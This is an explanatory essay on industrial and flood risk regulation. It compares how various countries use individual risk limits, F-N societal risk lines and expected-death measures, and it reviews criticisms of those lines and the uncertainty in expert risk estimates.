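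Ireland is revising its rules. The draft *Guidance on Technical Land-Use Planning Advice* (2026), which the Irish Health and Safety Authority (HSA) put out for comment in March, requires a development to satisfy both the individual and the societal risk criteria. For a new hazardous site, the individual limit is 1 in a million a year for the public and 5 in a million for people at workplaces nearby. According to the HSA's web page *Land Use Planning*, it has the second test because societal risk is likely to be the deciding factor where many people are involved.

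The Irish societal test relies mostly on a single figure, the expectation value, which is the PLL expressed per million years. The regulator always advises against a proposal with a value above 10,000, or one expected death a century. Between 100 and 10,000, the operator must show that it has done everything reasonably practicable. Above 450, it must also supply an F-N curve, although a later passage in the draft requires one for the whole range from 100 to 10,000.

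The imaginary sites P, Q and R would each score 200. That is below the level at which the HSA is sure to ask for a curve, so the test might not distinguish the village from the cottages.

For new buildings near an existing site, the HSA looks more closely when the expectation value at the development itself exceeds 2,000. The developer's homes would score 900. Even if the HSA drew their F-N curve, it would lie between the two Irish lines, so Ireland would probably allow the homes that Hong Kong would refuse. Both regulators use the same two measures and differ only in how they set the societal limit.

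The draft adds a section on gradual population build-up, the weakness the Buncefield Board saw in Britain. The HSA says this "cumulative risk" may be a reason to advise against a development, but it sets no numerical limit and will use its judgement. In its cover note, *Amendments to Guidance on Technical Land-use Planning* (2026), the HSA also admits that planning authorities were supposed to interpret general advice themselves but have not done so. It will therefore keep giving advice site by site.

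### Reactors in Britain and dams abroad

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which took over nuclear safety from HSE, has kept both limits. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) set a level of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk of death to any person off the site, with an objective of 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the level is 1 in 100,000 a year and the objective 1 in 10 million. That level is ten times stricter than HSE's general criterion extended to 100 deaths. It also counts delayed deaths, including those from cancer years later, which the Dutch calculation for chemical sites leaves out.

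A societal limit suits dams well because one failure can kill many people. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F-N charts are the most common criteria among authorities that use risk estimates to decide on dam safety. The Australian National Committee on Large Dams, in its *Guidelines on Risk Assessment* (2003), set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on the risk to the most exposed person at existing dams. Its societal line falls from 1 in 1,000 a year at one death to 1 in 100,000 at 100 deaths and stays level after that. The committee doubted that engineers could assure a lower risk with the dam technology of the time. The US Army Corps of Engineers uses the same individual limit and a similar line, but refers cases with more than 1,000 possible deaths to a special review.

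The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the American West, uses an f-N chart, with a small *f*, instead of an F-N curve. The chart plots the yearly chance that a dam fails against the average number of deaths if it does. For example, a dam might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure might be equally likely to happen by day, killing 10 people, or at night, killing 1,000. The f-N chart would show one point at 505 deaths. An F-N curve would show a 1 in 200,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people. The average is enough to compare dams by expected deaths, but it doesn't show that a failure could kill 1,000.

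### Leaving one limit out, or both

Switzerland comes closest to using only a societal limit. Its Ordinance on Protection against Major Accidents (1991) aims to protect the population and the environment from *serious* damage. The authorities compare a site's cumulative curve with two lines that start at ten deaths, and use similar scales for polluted water and damaged property. If the curve falls between the lines, they weigh the operator's interests against the public's.

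There is no numerical limit on the risk to one person. The couple in the farmhouse at site P face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, but their accident kills only two people, too few to appear on the graph. They rely instead on the operator's general duty to take available and affordable safety measures. That duty may well protect them, but it gives them no figure to hold the operator to.

Germany uses neither limit. According to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, German planners assume a standard accident, called a "reference scenario", without estimating any frequencies. They calculate how far the accident could do harm and keep housing beyond that distance. If they lack details of the site, they can use standard distances of 200 to 1,500 metres, depending on the substance.

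A distance of this kind can largely serve as an individual limit. The Danish agency argues that if the reference accident happens about once in 100,000 years, and a gas cloud covers a tenth of the area it could reach, a person at the edge of the distance has a risk of about 1 in a million a year. That estimate holds only if the reference accident is about that rare, which the German method does not check.

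It does much less for societal risk. The German rules leave out the collapse of a tank, the delayed ignition of a gas cloud, and the failure of several containers in one fire. At the chlorine site, the calculation would therefore omit the only release that can reach the developer's 900 residents. The agency objects that analysing only reference accidents amounts to denying that larger ones can happen. It adds that societal risk depends on those larger accidents, since the risk arises where many people live just outside the safety distance.

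France has no formal F-N criterion, but it still requires larger accidents to be rarer. It sorts accidents into classes of frequency and seriousness, each ten times the one before, and marks which combinations are acceptable. The Danish agency found that the grid's boundaries have slopes similar to those of the Dutch and Flemish lines.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The United States has safety goals for both individual and societal risk from nuclear power, but they guide regulatory policy and are not conditions of a plant's licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted them in *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants* (1986). The goals are that individuals should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and that societal risks should be no greater than those of other ways of generating electricity and should add little to the other risks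 society faces.

The NRC then gave each goal a number. For the first, the average risk of prompt death in a reactor accident, among people living within a mile of the site boundary, should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. For the second, the risk of death from cancer caused by the plant, among people within ten miles, should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, these came to about 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer.

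Both are averages of individual risk. To check the second, an analyst adds up the cancer risks of everyone within ten miles and divides by the number of people, *M*. That sum is the PLL, so the goal is:

PLL ÷ *M* ≤ 1 in 500,000, or PLL ≤ *M* ÷ 500,000

An F-N criterion fixes how often an accident with a given number of deaths may happen, regardless of how many people live nearby. The American goal caps only the expected number of deaths per year, and the cap rises in proportion to the population. If 100,000 people live within ten miles, the goal allows 0.2 expected cancer deaths a year, which could come from one accident with 1,000 deaths every 5,000 years. If a million people live there, it allows an accident with 10,000 deaths just as often.

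The goal also does not distinguish between a single accident that causes a thousand cancers and small yearly releases that cause the same number over time. Despite its name, the societal goal is a second individual goal that covers a different cause of death and a larger area.

Averaging weakens the individual goal as well. Suppose 100 people live within a mile, and one of them has a risk of 5 in a million a year while the rest have practically none. The average is 1 in 20 million, so the plant passes easily, though that person's risk is ten times the goal. To catch such cases, HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person at the nearest house.

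The NRC responded to the worry about total deaths by saying it expected the prompt-death goal to be stricter in practice, so a plant that met it would generally cause far fewer cancers than the societal goal allowed. That makes the societal goal largely redundant, and the societal goal still doesn't limit the size of any one accident.

The 1986 statement came closer to one when it asked NRC staff to examine a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once per million years of reactor operation. The staff struggled to define "large", found that the guideline would be much stricter than the health goals, and recommended dropping it in 1993. They instead use two stand-ins, 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to the reactor core and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release. These limit how often accidents happen, regardless of the population, but don't account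 for how many people would die.

### How the Dutch set the height of a dyke

The Dutch flood standards use individual and societal risk limits for different purposes. Since January 2017, the law has set a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each of more than 200 stretches of dyke, dune and dam, based on three considerations. The government aims to have every stretch up to standard by 2050.

The first is a floor for individuals. Nobody behind a dyke should have a yearly risk of drowning above 1 in 100,000, which is ten times the Dutch limit for industrial sites. A person's risk is the chance of a flood, multiplied by the chance of not getting out in time and by the chance that someone who stays will die. The floor therefore fixes the largest chance of flooding that a stretch may have:

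*P* = 0.00001 ÷ ((1 − share evacuated) × share of those remaining who die)

The second is a cost-benefit test, which looks for the point where strengthening the dyke further would cost more than the damage it prevents. A simple version, which leaves out economic growth and the rising sea, shows how it works. Suppose that every tenfold cut in the chance of flooding costs an amount *C*, a flood does damage *D*, and the discount rate, which converts future losses into present ones, is *r*. The total cost is lowest when:

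*P* = *C* × *r* ÷ (2.3 × *D*)

The more there is to lose behind the dyke, the smaller the chance of flooding should be.

The floor and the cost-benefit test can give very different answers. Take a city where a flood would do €5 billion of damage, making floods ten times less likely costs €100 million, and the discount rate is 3%. The cost-benefit test allows a flood about once in 3,800 years. If a fifth of the people escape and 1% of the rest die, the floor allows one every 800 years, so the cost-benefit test is stricter and sets the standard.

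In a small, deep polder with a few farms, a flood might do €200 million of damage and a tenfold improvement in protection might cost €50 million. The cost-benefit test would allow a flood about every 300 years. But if the water rises too fast for anyone to leave and kills 5% of the residents, the floor allows at most one every 5,000 years. Without the floor, the people on those farms would bear a high risk because there are too few of them to justify a stronger dyke.

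The government takes the stricter of the two results and then checks separately for large death tolls. Neither result addresses these, since even the cost-benefit test gives every death the same weight, as Jongejan noted of earlier flood studies. Analysts looked for places where a single flood could kill a great many people, and the government tightened the standard for some of those stretches. It did the same where a flood could knock out nationally important infrastructure. One short stretch, beside the Borssele nuclear power station, has a standard of 1 in a million a year. Most other stretches have standards set in steps from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year.

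Each stretch gets a single number that engineers can design to, and the law contains no F-N line. The individual floor is the same everywhere, while protection against mass drowning varies from place to place, much as Jongejan had recommended for societal risk. The drawback is that the third step relies on judgement. Residents can check a dyke against the floor, but no published line shows how many deaths in one flood would have justified a stricter standard.

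## What is wrong with drawing a line on an F-N graph?

Dutch flood law does not use an F-N line, and some risk analysts think the regulators of chemical sites should not either. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent judgements, and that it is better to minimise the average harm from accidents. They object to using the line as a test, but the F-N curve is still a good way to show a site's risk, and regulators sometimes use it only to describe risk. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, for example, uses the curves to compare fatal accidents on the railways with those on the roads and in the air.

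### Anchor, slope and smallest N

Anyone who draws a criterion line has to decide how high it starts, how steeply it falls and which accidents it covers. The usual form, which Jongejan sets out, is:

F(N) ≤ *C* ÷ Nᵅ

*C* is the frequency that the line would allow for accidents with one or more deaths. On logarithmic axes, the line has a slope of −α, and most regulators choose an α between 1 and 2. A horizontal line would cap the frequency of fatal accidents whatever their size. A vertical line, like Hong Kong's cut-off at 1,000 deaths, rules out accidents above a certain size, however rare they are.

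A regulator can also anchor the line at some other number of deaths, as HSE did with its point at 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year. The slope then matters in both directions:

| Deaths | Slope −1 through HSE's point | Slope −2 through HSE's point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |

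The steeper line is stricter about the largest accidents and more lenient about the smaller ones. So whether a slope of −2 is the stricter choice depends on where the regulator anchored the line.

The N at which the line starts can matter as much as its slope. The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, so a plant whose worst accident would kill nine people passes the societal test however frequent that accident is, and only the individual limit protects those nine.

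### The price of a slope of −2

A line with a slope of −1 is neutral about the scale of accidents. If a site has one possible accident and its frequency lies exactly on such a line, the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths is always *C*, so the PLL is the same whether the accident kills ten people or a thousand.

The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so the PLL it allows shrinks as the accident grows, which is called scale aversion. An accident that kills ten people may have a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, which is a PLL of one death per 10,000 years. One that kills 1,000 may have a frequency of 1 in a billion a year, which is a PLL of one death per million years. The line therefore allows a hundred times fewer expected deaths from the larger accident.

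Analysts often call a more than proportionate dislike of large accidents "risk aversion", but economists use that phrase for a dislike of gambles, such as preferring a certain loss of £100 to a one in ten chance of losing £1,000. Jongejan, following work by Bedford, warns against confusing the two. A regulator may dislike large accidents in this way without having any view about gambles.

In his slides *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj calculates the cost of scale aversion. He values preventing one death at 7 million Swiss francs and treats the slope as the exponent in a formula for harm. With a slope of −2, harm grows with the square of the number of deaths, so each death in an accident that kills 100 counts for 700 million francs. The accident then costs about 69 billion francs more than 100 separate deaths. For an accident that kills 1,000, the extra cost is nearly 7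 trillion francs. With a slope of −3, the extra cost for 1,000 deaths is about 7,000 trillion francs, and Høj notes that the whole world produces less than 100 trillion francs' worth a year.

These figures start the count at one death, but the Dutch line starts at ten. If ten deaths at once count as ten ordinary deaths, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts for a hundred times the usual value, not a thousand. That still comes to 700 billion francs for a single accident, a very large sum to settle by choosing the slope of a line. Høj recommends estimating the indirect consequences of large accidents, such as disruption to the economy, and adding them to the harm explicitly. This would take more work, but other people could then dispute the estimate.

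### A safer site that fails

Suppose two sites are subject to the Dutch line, which is 0.001 divided by N². Site X has possible accidents of every size from ten deaths to 1,000, and its curve lies exactly on the line throughout that range. Site Y has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10 million a year, slightly more than the 1 in 10 million the line allows.

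| | Site X | Site Y |
|---|---|---|
| F(10) | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 10 million |
| F(100) | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in 10 million |
| F(1,000) | 1 in a billion | 0 |
| Verdict | Passes | Fails |
| PLL per year | 1.9 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| Harm per year if an accident counts as N² | 0.010 | 0.0011 |

X's PLL is the sum of the heights of its curve at each whole number of deaths. The flat stretch from one death to ten contributes 1 in 10,000, and the slope from there to 1,000 deaths contributes another 0.9 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths is therefore about 18 times as high at the site that passes as at the site that fails.

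The Dutch line rejects the better site whether we measure harm by expected deaths or give large accidents more weight, as the line's slope of −2 is meant to do. The slope implies that the harm of an accident grows with the square of the number of deaths, and by that measure X is still about nine times worse than Y.

This happens because the test looks at a single point on each curve. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, a paper for a workshop in Trondheim, set out the reasoning. Divide the height of the site's curve by the height of the line at every number of deaths, and take the largest result:

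*v* = the largest value of F(N) ÷ C(N)

Here C(N) is the height of the line at N deaths. The site passes if *v* is at most 1, so X passes with a score of exactly 1 and Y fails with 1.1. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule because it ranks options only by their worst feature. Y's curve is about 90 times lower than the line at ten deaths, but this does not improve its score.

With a slope of −1 the distortion is smaller. Høj compares two sites that are both just acceptable under such a line. The first has one possible accident, which lies on the line, and the second has a curve that touches the line at every whole number of deaths. The second site's PLL is 7.5 times the first's.

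Jongejan reaches a similar conclusion by asking what a regulator would have to believe for the line to be right. Suppose a site has two possible accidents, one that kills ten people and happens once in 100 years, and one that kills 100 and happens once in 10,000 years. A regulator judges the site barely acceptable and draws a line through the corners of the site's F-N curve. The operator then eliminates the larger accident. How often may the smaller one now happen?

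With the 100-death accident eliminated, the line allows the ten-death accident a frequency of 1.01 in 100 a year, the combined frequency of the two original accidents. A regulator who gives every death the same weight should allow 1.1 in 100, which restores the original expected deaths. One who weights accidents by the square of the deaths should allow 2 in 100, because eliminating the larger accident removed half the harm by that measure. The line is right only if 100 deaths at once are no worse than ten, which nobody who cares about societal risk believes.

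### Adding up the harm instead

Evans and Verlander propose to minimise expected disutility, which means the average harm. The regulator decides how bad an accident with *n* deaths is, *D*(*n*), multiplies it by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results for the whole site:

Expected disutility = Σ *f*ᵢ × *D*(*n*ᵢ)

If *D*(*n*) is *n*, the sum is the PLL. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately bad can use *n*² or some other function. Every accident counts towards the total, so one favourable ratio can't obscure most of X's risk. The last two rows of the table above are sums of this kind.

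Under the proposal, the regulator still has to decide what *D* should be, which is the hard question. Jongejan doubts that *D* can depend on the number of deaths alone, or that the harms of different accidents simply add up. People who have just lived through several small accidents may view the prospect of a ten-death accident differently from people who have not. Still, a regulator who draws a line is answering the same question, without having to write the function down.

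### Merging and splitting

Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency a more serious fault than unreasonable verdicts. Evans and Høj give an example with a deliberately lenient line that allows a frequency of 1 ÷ N a year. One system has an accident once every ten years that kills ten people, and another has an accident once every 100 years that kills 100 people. Both are exactly on the line, so both are barely tolerable.

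If the two systems are put under one management and the combined system gets both allowances, its limit is 2 ÷ N. Accidents with ten or more deaths then have a frequency of 0.11 a year, where the line allows 0.2, and accidents with 100 or more have a frequency of 0.01, where it allows 0.02. The score *v* is 0.55, so the combined system appears to have almost half its allowance to spare, though the accidents have not changed.

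The problem is worse if the frequencies rise by half. Each system then scores 1.5 and fails, but the merged system scores 0.83 and passes. The PLL avoids this because it adds across systems. Each original system has a PLL of one death a year and the two together have a PLL of two, which is the sum of what the regulator allowed them.

In practice, a regulator usually gives every site the same allowance, whatever its size, which causes the opposite error. Suppose a site subject to the Dutch line has two tanks, each with a frequency of 1 in 10 million a year for an accident that kills 100 people. The site's total is 2 in 10 million, twice the limit, so it fails. If the owner sells one tank to another company, there are two sites and both pass. The neighbours live with the same two tanks, but the permitted frequency has doubled.

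The Netherlands once had a partial defence against this. Jongejan explains that the individual limit used to apply to neighbouring plants, so two companies created by a split would almost certainly have been too close to each other, and one would have had to shut down. The 2004 decree dropped this rule.

Britain's HSE applies its 50-death criterion to a "single major industrial activity", which it defines as "an industrial activity from which risk is assessed as a whole". All of one company's units on a site count together, so the company can't meet the criterion by submitting its tanks one at a time. But the definition doesn't clearly stop it from meeting the criterion by selling a tank, especially if the new owner puts up a fence.

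Comparing how strict two countries' limits are means little unless both limits cover the same thing. HSE's criterion sets one limit for a whole railway line, whatever its length, whereas the Dutch guide value for transport sets one for each kilometre. For accidents with 100 deaths or more, the Dutch limit is 1 in a million a year per kilometre, while HSE's criterion, extended at a slope of −1, allows 1 in 10,000 a year for the whole line. The Dutch limits add up to the same total over 100 kilometres, and on a longer route the Dutch rule is more lenient.

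Replacing the line with a cap on expected harm would not solve this. If every site may have a PLL of 1 in 10,000, two sites may have 2 in 10,000 between them, so an owner gains just as much by splitting a site. Evans and Verlander avoid the problem only because they want to minimise expected harm, which leaves no fixed allowance to multiply.

### A national limit, divided up

HSE's criterion applies to each site separately, whereas the opposite approach fixes the national total first. If all of Britain's COMAH sites, about 1,400 of them, were exactly at 1 in 5,000 a year, the country would have an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years, and each site would still meet the criterion. Most sites are far below that level, but the criterion doesn't require them to be.

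J. K. Vrijling, a Delft professor who supervised Jongejan's thesis, proposed with colleagues to set a limit for each activity across the whole country and divide it among the installations. The national test is:

E(N) + *k* × σ ≤ β × 100

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year from the activity, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly number. The constant *k* is 3 in the Dutch flood committee's version. The policy factor, β, depends on how voluntary the activity is and how much it benefits the people at risk. It ranges from 10 for an activity like mountaineering to 0.01 for a risk that people have not chosen and gain nothing from. Vrijling fitted these values to accident statistics, assuming that the risks people live with now are roughly the risks they accept.

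The national limit leads to a line for each site. A rare accident with frequency *f* and *n* deaths adds about *f* × *n*² to the square of σ. If there are *M* similar, independent sites, σ is about *n* × √(*M* × *f*), and the expected number of deaths is negligible beside it. Putting this into the test gives:

*f* ≤ (100 × β ÷ *k*)² ÷ (*M* × *n*²)

This line has a slope of −2, so a government that wants to keep bad years from being much worse than average years will arrive at the Dutch slope, whatever it thinks about the pain of large accidents. The formula also contains the number of sites, *M*. With β at 0.01 and *k* at 3, the limit for the whole country is 0.11 ÷ *n*², and the Dutch line of 0.001 ÷ *n*² would be the right share for each site if there were about 110 sites. If there were 1,000, each site's line should be nine times lower.

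Equal shares make sense only for similar sites. Jongejan works through an unequal division for lorries carrying dangerous goods. The national F-N curve for this traffic just touches a line of 1.5 ÷ N² a year, which Jongejan takes as the national budget and divides among six imagined routes in proportion to their traffic. One unit of traffic is a threshold quantity from EU major-accident law, 200 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas and 25 tonnes for chlorine. The busiest route carries 250,000 tonnes of gas and 5,000 tonnes of chlorine a year, which makes 1,450 units, or 36% of the total, so its line is 0.54 ÷ N². The quietest has 4% of the traffic and gets 0.06 ÷ N².

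Splitting a route no longer gains anything, because the two halves must share the original allowance. But the scheme still judges each route by a line, so it would still prefer X to Y. It also takes today's traffic accident total as the standard, which may be too high or needlessly low. Jongejan admits that this assumption is controversial, and also criticizes the policy factor. A poor man who drives an unsafe old car to work has little choice, yet he accepts the risk because he has no other way to get there. Jongejan would rather base the factor on what it would cost people to avoid the risk.

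### Do people want large accidents to count for more?

Scale aversion is harder to defend because it is not clear that the public shares it. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues drew on several empirical studies to argue that there was too little justification for modeling an accident's effect on society with any function of the number of deaths, including α = 1 and α = 2. One reason they gave is that people treat an accident as a signal about the future, so a small accident in a poorly understood technology may alarm them more than a bus crash with many deaths.

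Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, used people's willingness to pay to compare the value of safety on the London Underground with its value on the roads. They found that it should be substantially higher on the Underground, entirely because of concerns about control, voluntariness and responsibility. The possibility of a catastrophe with many deaths apparently did not raise the value.

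HSE later commissioned a larger programme. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) describes one part, in which 78 people first said which of two unnamed risks of death they would rather see increased by a few chances in 50 million, and how big that increase would have to be before they changed their minds. They then answered the same questions knowing the causes of death. The difference between the answers shows how much people dread a particular kind of death.

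People dreaded murder, train accidents, drowning and fires in public places. Their feelings about hazardous plants were more mixed. But people also cared less about cutting a risk that was already tiny, which roughly cancelled out the dread. The researchers concluded that the government should value every life at the £1.38 million it then used for roads.

The sample was small. A more basic problem is that surveys of passengers can't settle whether societal risk criteria, such as F-N lines, should be scale-averse, because those criteria are about the concerns of citizens. Someone deciding how much to pay for their own safety has little reason to care how many others would die in the same crash. Michael Spackman, who wrote another part of the HSE research, observed that the scale of accidents may matter more to people thinking as citizens than to people thinking as users.

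Evidence suggests that people judging as citizens care mainly about blame. In the HSE programme, people choosing on society's behalf gave priority to preventing deaths among the young, deaths after long suffering, and deaths that were somebody else's fault. They put a much higher priority on preventing rail deaths than car deaths when the drivers had caused their own crashes, but the ratio fell to 1.16 to 1 when the drivers were blameless. *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety* (Covey, Robinson and colleagues, 2010) also found a premium for preventing deaths caused by a failure of the rail system, compared with deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

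Officials do seem to be scale-averse. Jongejan cites research from 1991 that found that decision makers typically give greater weight to larger accidents. This might be because they understand something about disasters that surveys miss, or only because they are more likely to lose their jobs over one accident that kills 100 people than over 100 accidents that kill one person each.

### Why HSE came to prefer PLL

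For a time, HSE inspectors used both kinds of measure. Their tools for estimating societal risk calculated a PLL and a "risk integral", which multiplies each accident's frequency by the number of deaths raised to a power greater than one. The boundary values that HSE gave fit a power of about 1.4, at which 100 deaths in one accident count as much as about 630 separate deaths. In the same circular, HSE told inspectors to rely on the PLL because "recent research has questioned the use of explicit mathematic scale aversion". HSE did not name the research, but the British valuation studies would have given it good reason for doubt.

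The change removed a debatable exponent but left a hidden choice about where the line stops. The upper boundary of 75,000 deaths per million years comes from adding up the heights of the line through HSE's 50-death criterion, and that sum has no natural stopping point. HSE's figure matches a line that stops at 1,000 deaths. Its lower boundary, 520, matches a line a hundred times lower that stops at 100. If both lines had stopped at 1,000, the lower boundary would have been about 750.

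The conversion also loosened the test for some sites. The boundary of 75,000 is the PLL of a site like X, whose curve follows the line for its whole length. A site with only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people, could have that accident about once in 670 years before its PLL reached the boundary. Under HSE's original criterion, such an accident is intolerable if it is more frequent than once in 5,000 years. HSE kept that criterion and used the PLL mainly to decide how much analysis an operator owed, which limits the effect of the looser test. An inspector who looked only at the PLL would have missed the problem, just as they couldn't distinguish a village from 200 scattered cottages by PLL alone.

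### What a line can do that an average can't

In its 2001 statement, HSE admitted that the F-N method was "not without its drawbacks", but found it helpful "in the absence of much else" if people used it sensibly. It also valued the curves for comparing industrial accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with.

Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk acceptance criteria*, lecture slides to accompany a textbook by Rausand, write that a good measure of risk should be easy for decision makers to understand and robust against manipulation. An F-N line is easy to understand, since a councillor can see whether one line crosses another, but it is also easy to manipulate, as the sale of the tank shows.

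Haugen and Rausand also give a reason to look beyond expected deaths. The average loss in a cost-benefit calculation never actually occurs. In any year, either there is no accident and the operator has paid for precautions without seeing a benefit, or there is an accident and the losses are far above the average. Haugen and Rausand conclude that it may be necessary to consider the maximum loss as well as the expected one.

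A line can limit large accidents much more strictly than a cap on PLL does, as the Dutch numbers show. Suppose a regulator replaced the Dutch line with a cap on PLL just high enough to let site X through, 1.9 expected deaths per 10,000 years. A site whose only possible accident would kill 1,000 people could then have that accident up to 1.9 times per 10 million years. The Dutch line allows it once per billion years, about 190 times less often. A regulator who worries about X passing should also worry about this site passing the cap.

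The line's errors are also limited. If the only possible accidents kill between ten and 1,000 people, X is the worst site that can pass the Dutch line. Any site that passes therefore has an expected toll of at most about one death in 5,000 years, whatever the shape of its curve. Evans and Verlander showed that the line ranks sites badly. That matters a great deal when someone is choosing between two sites for a new plant, but less when an official only wants to know whether a site is dangerous enough to look at more closely.

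Regulators have mostly kept their F-N lines. DNV GL (2015), a consultancy writing for the European Maritime Safety Agency, included updated F-N criteria in a review of the risk criteria that different industries use. Evans and Høj were still arguing against such criteria at Trondheim eight years later. Ireland's 2026 draft uses expected deaths as the main test and adds an F-N curve for the riskier proposals.

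Such a combination would have given sensible results for X and Y. Suppose a regulator capped the PLL at 1 in 10,000 a year and the frequency of accidents with 100 or more deaths at 1 in 5 million a year. X would fail the PLL cap, and Y would pass both. A third site, whose only possible accident would kill 100 people once in 2 million years, would pass the PLL cap but fail the frequency cap. The regulator would still have to justify the two caps, and an owner could still get round both by selling a tank.

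## How reliable are the numbers that the two tests judge?

Site Y failed the Dutch societal test because the frequency of its one accident was 10% above the line. Nobody can estimate to within 10% how often a chemical tank will burst. When several expert teams assessed the same plant, some of their frequency estimates differed by a factor of more than 10,000, so whether a site passes can depend on who does the calculation.

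### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

From 1988 to 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an early comparison of studies that separate expert teams had made of the same subject. According to the project's entry on CORDIS, the EU's research database, the Dutch environment ministry was to run a risk program called SAFETI independently of another team, to show how much the results depended on the analyst rather than the method. The exercise did not cover F-N curves. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the eleven teams' results differed very widely, but that the organisers could not trace the causes in enough detail.

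A second exercise, the ASSURANCE project, ran from 1998 to 2001 to find those causes. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries, HSE and TNO among them, analysed the same ammonia store. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks for 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and lorries. All the teams received the same documents and visited the site once. The organisers invented the weather and surroundings to keep the plant anonymous, and they put unusually many people nearby so that differences between the teams' results would show up.

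The frequency estimates varied widely. For a break in one ten-inch pipe, they ranged from 1 in 50 million a year to 1 in 2,500. One team counted 100 metres of the pipe and assumed it was in use for 20 hours a year, while another counted 900 metres in constant use. Those two choices alone change the estimate by a factor of almost 4,000. Teams also chose different failure rates, sometimes from the same source.

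The organisers then gave all the teams the same length of pipe, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The range for the ten-inch pipe shrank to a factor of six. Lauridsen and colleagues put the remaining spread at a factor of ten to a hundred for nearly all the accidents, although the figures they report for a burst road tanker still differ by a factor of about 3,000.

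The estimates differed most for the arm that unloads ammonia from lorries, where they still varied by a factor of 14,000. One team had split the failure into four causes, found data for only one, and guessed values for the other three. These guesses largely determined its result.

The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. Some took the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that its whole contents escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the concrete wall around the tank would hold the liquid, and one team assumed a hole covering 40% of the roof. Estimates of how much of the ammonia spilled from a ship would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the accident as the most important source of uncertainty in the calculated risk.

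| Result | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a break in the ten-inch pipe, first attempt | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 2,500 | 20,000 |
| The same, with common assumptions | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 220,000 | 6 |
| Distance at which a burst pressurised tank could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m | 7 |
| Average distance to the individual-risk contour of 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m | 10 |
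| Average distance to the individual-risk contour of 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m | 2 |
| Deaths at which the F-N curve reaches 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 100 |

### Why the F-N curves differed more

On these figures, societal risk varied more than individual risk. Without the most pessimistic team, the range of deaths narrows to 20 to 200, but it is still wider than the range of distances.

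Geometry probably explains much of this. The number of people a gas cloud can kill depends on the area it covers, which grows with the square of its reach. If one team estimates that a cloud reaches ten times as far as another team does, its estimate of the area is about a hundred times as large. An error in distance therefore leads to a much larger error in the estimated number of deaths.

A small error in frequency can also move an individual-risk contour a long way where the risk barely changes with distance. Where the risk falls steeply, even a large error moves the contour only a little, which may be why the contours of 1 in a million agreed better than those of 1 in 100,000.

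The developer's homes at the imaginary chlorine site are the extreme case, because the individual risk there exactly equals the Dutch limit. If the estimated frequency of losing the whole tank rose by 10%, the limit would forbid all of them. The same change would hardly affect the result of the societal test, since the site is already far above the guide value.

The effect of an error depends on how close the site is to the limit. All six ASSURANCE teams that drew F-N curves put the ammonia plant above the Dutch line. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, that line allows ten deaths, and even the most optimistic team calculated 20. But HSE's 50-death criterion, extended at a slope of −1, allows 1,000 deaths at that frequency. The most pessimistic team's curve was above that point, and the other five were below it.

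Part of the spread came from the exercise itself, since in an ordinary assessment analysts can ask the plant's staff how long the pipe is. But the exercise may also understate the uncertainty, because teams that rely on the same handbooks can agree and all be wrong. Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's stated margin of error was much smaller than the differences between the teams.

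The teams agreed much better on how to rank the accidents by likelihood. All six that estimated frequencies ranked a road tanker bursting among the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require, without considering how likely each failure was, and ranked the same event among the most likely. Calculated frequencies may therefore be useful for ranking hazards at a plant even when they are a poor guide to whether the plant meets an absolute limit.

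### One program for everyone

A Dutch comparison in 2001 also found that consultants who used different programs got significantly different results. The Netherlands was about to make individual risk a binding limit, so a company's permit could depend on which consultant it hired. The government chose a single program, SAFETI-NL, in 2006 and made it compulsory in 2008. SAFETI-NL is a restricted version of SAFETI, a program made by the consultancy DNV. The *Reference Manual Bevi Risk Assessments* also fixed most of the inputs, including the accidents to consider and their frequencies.

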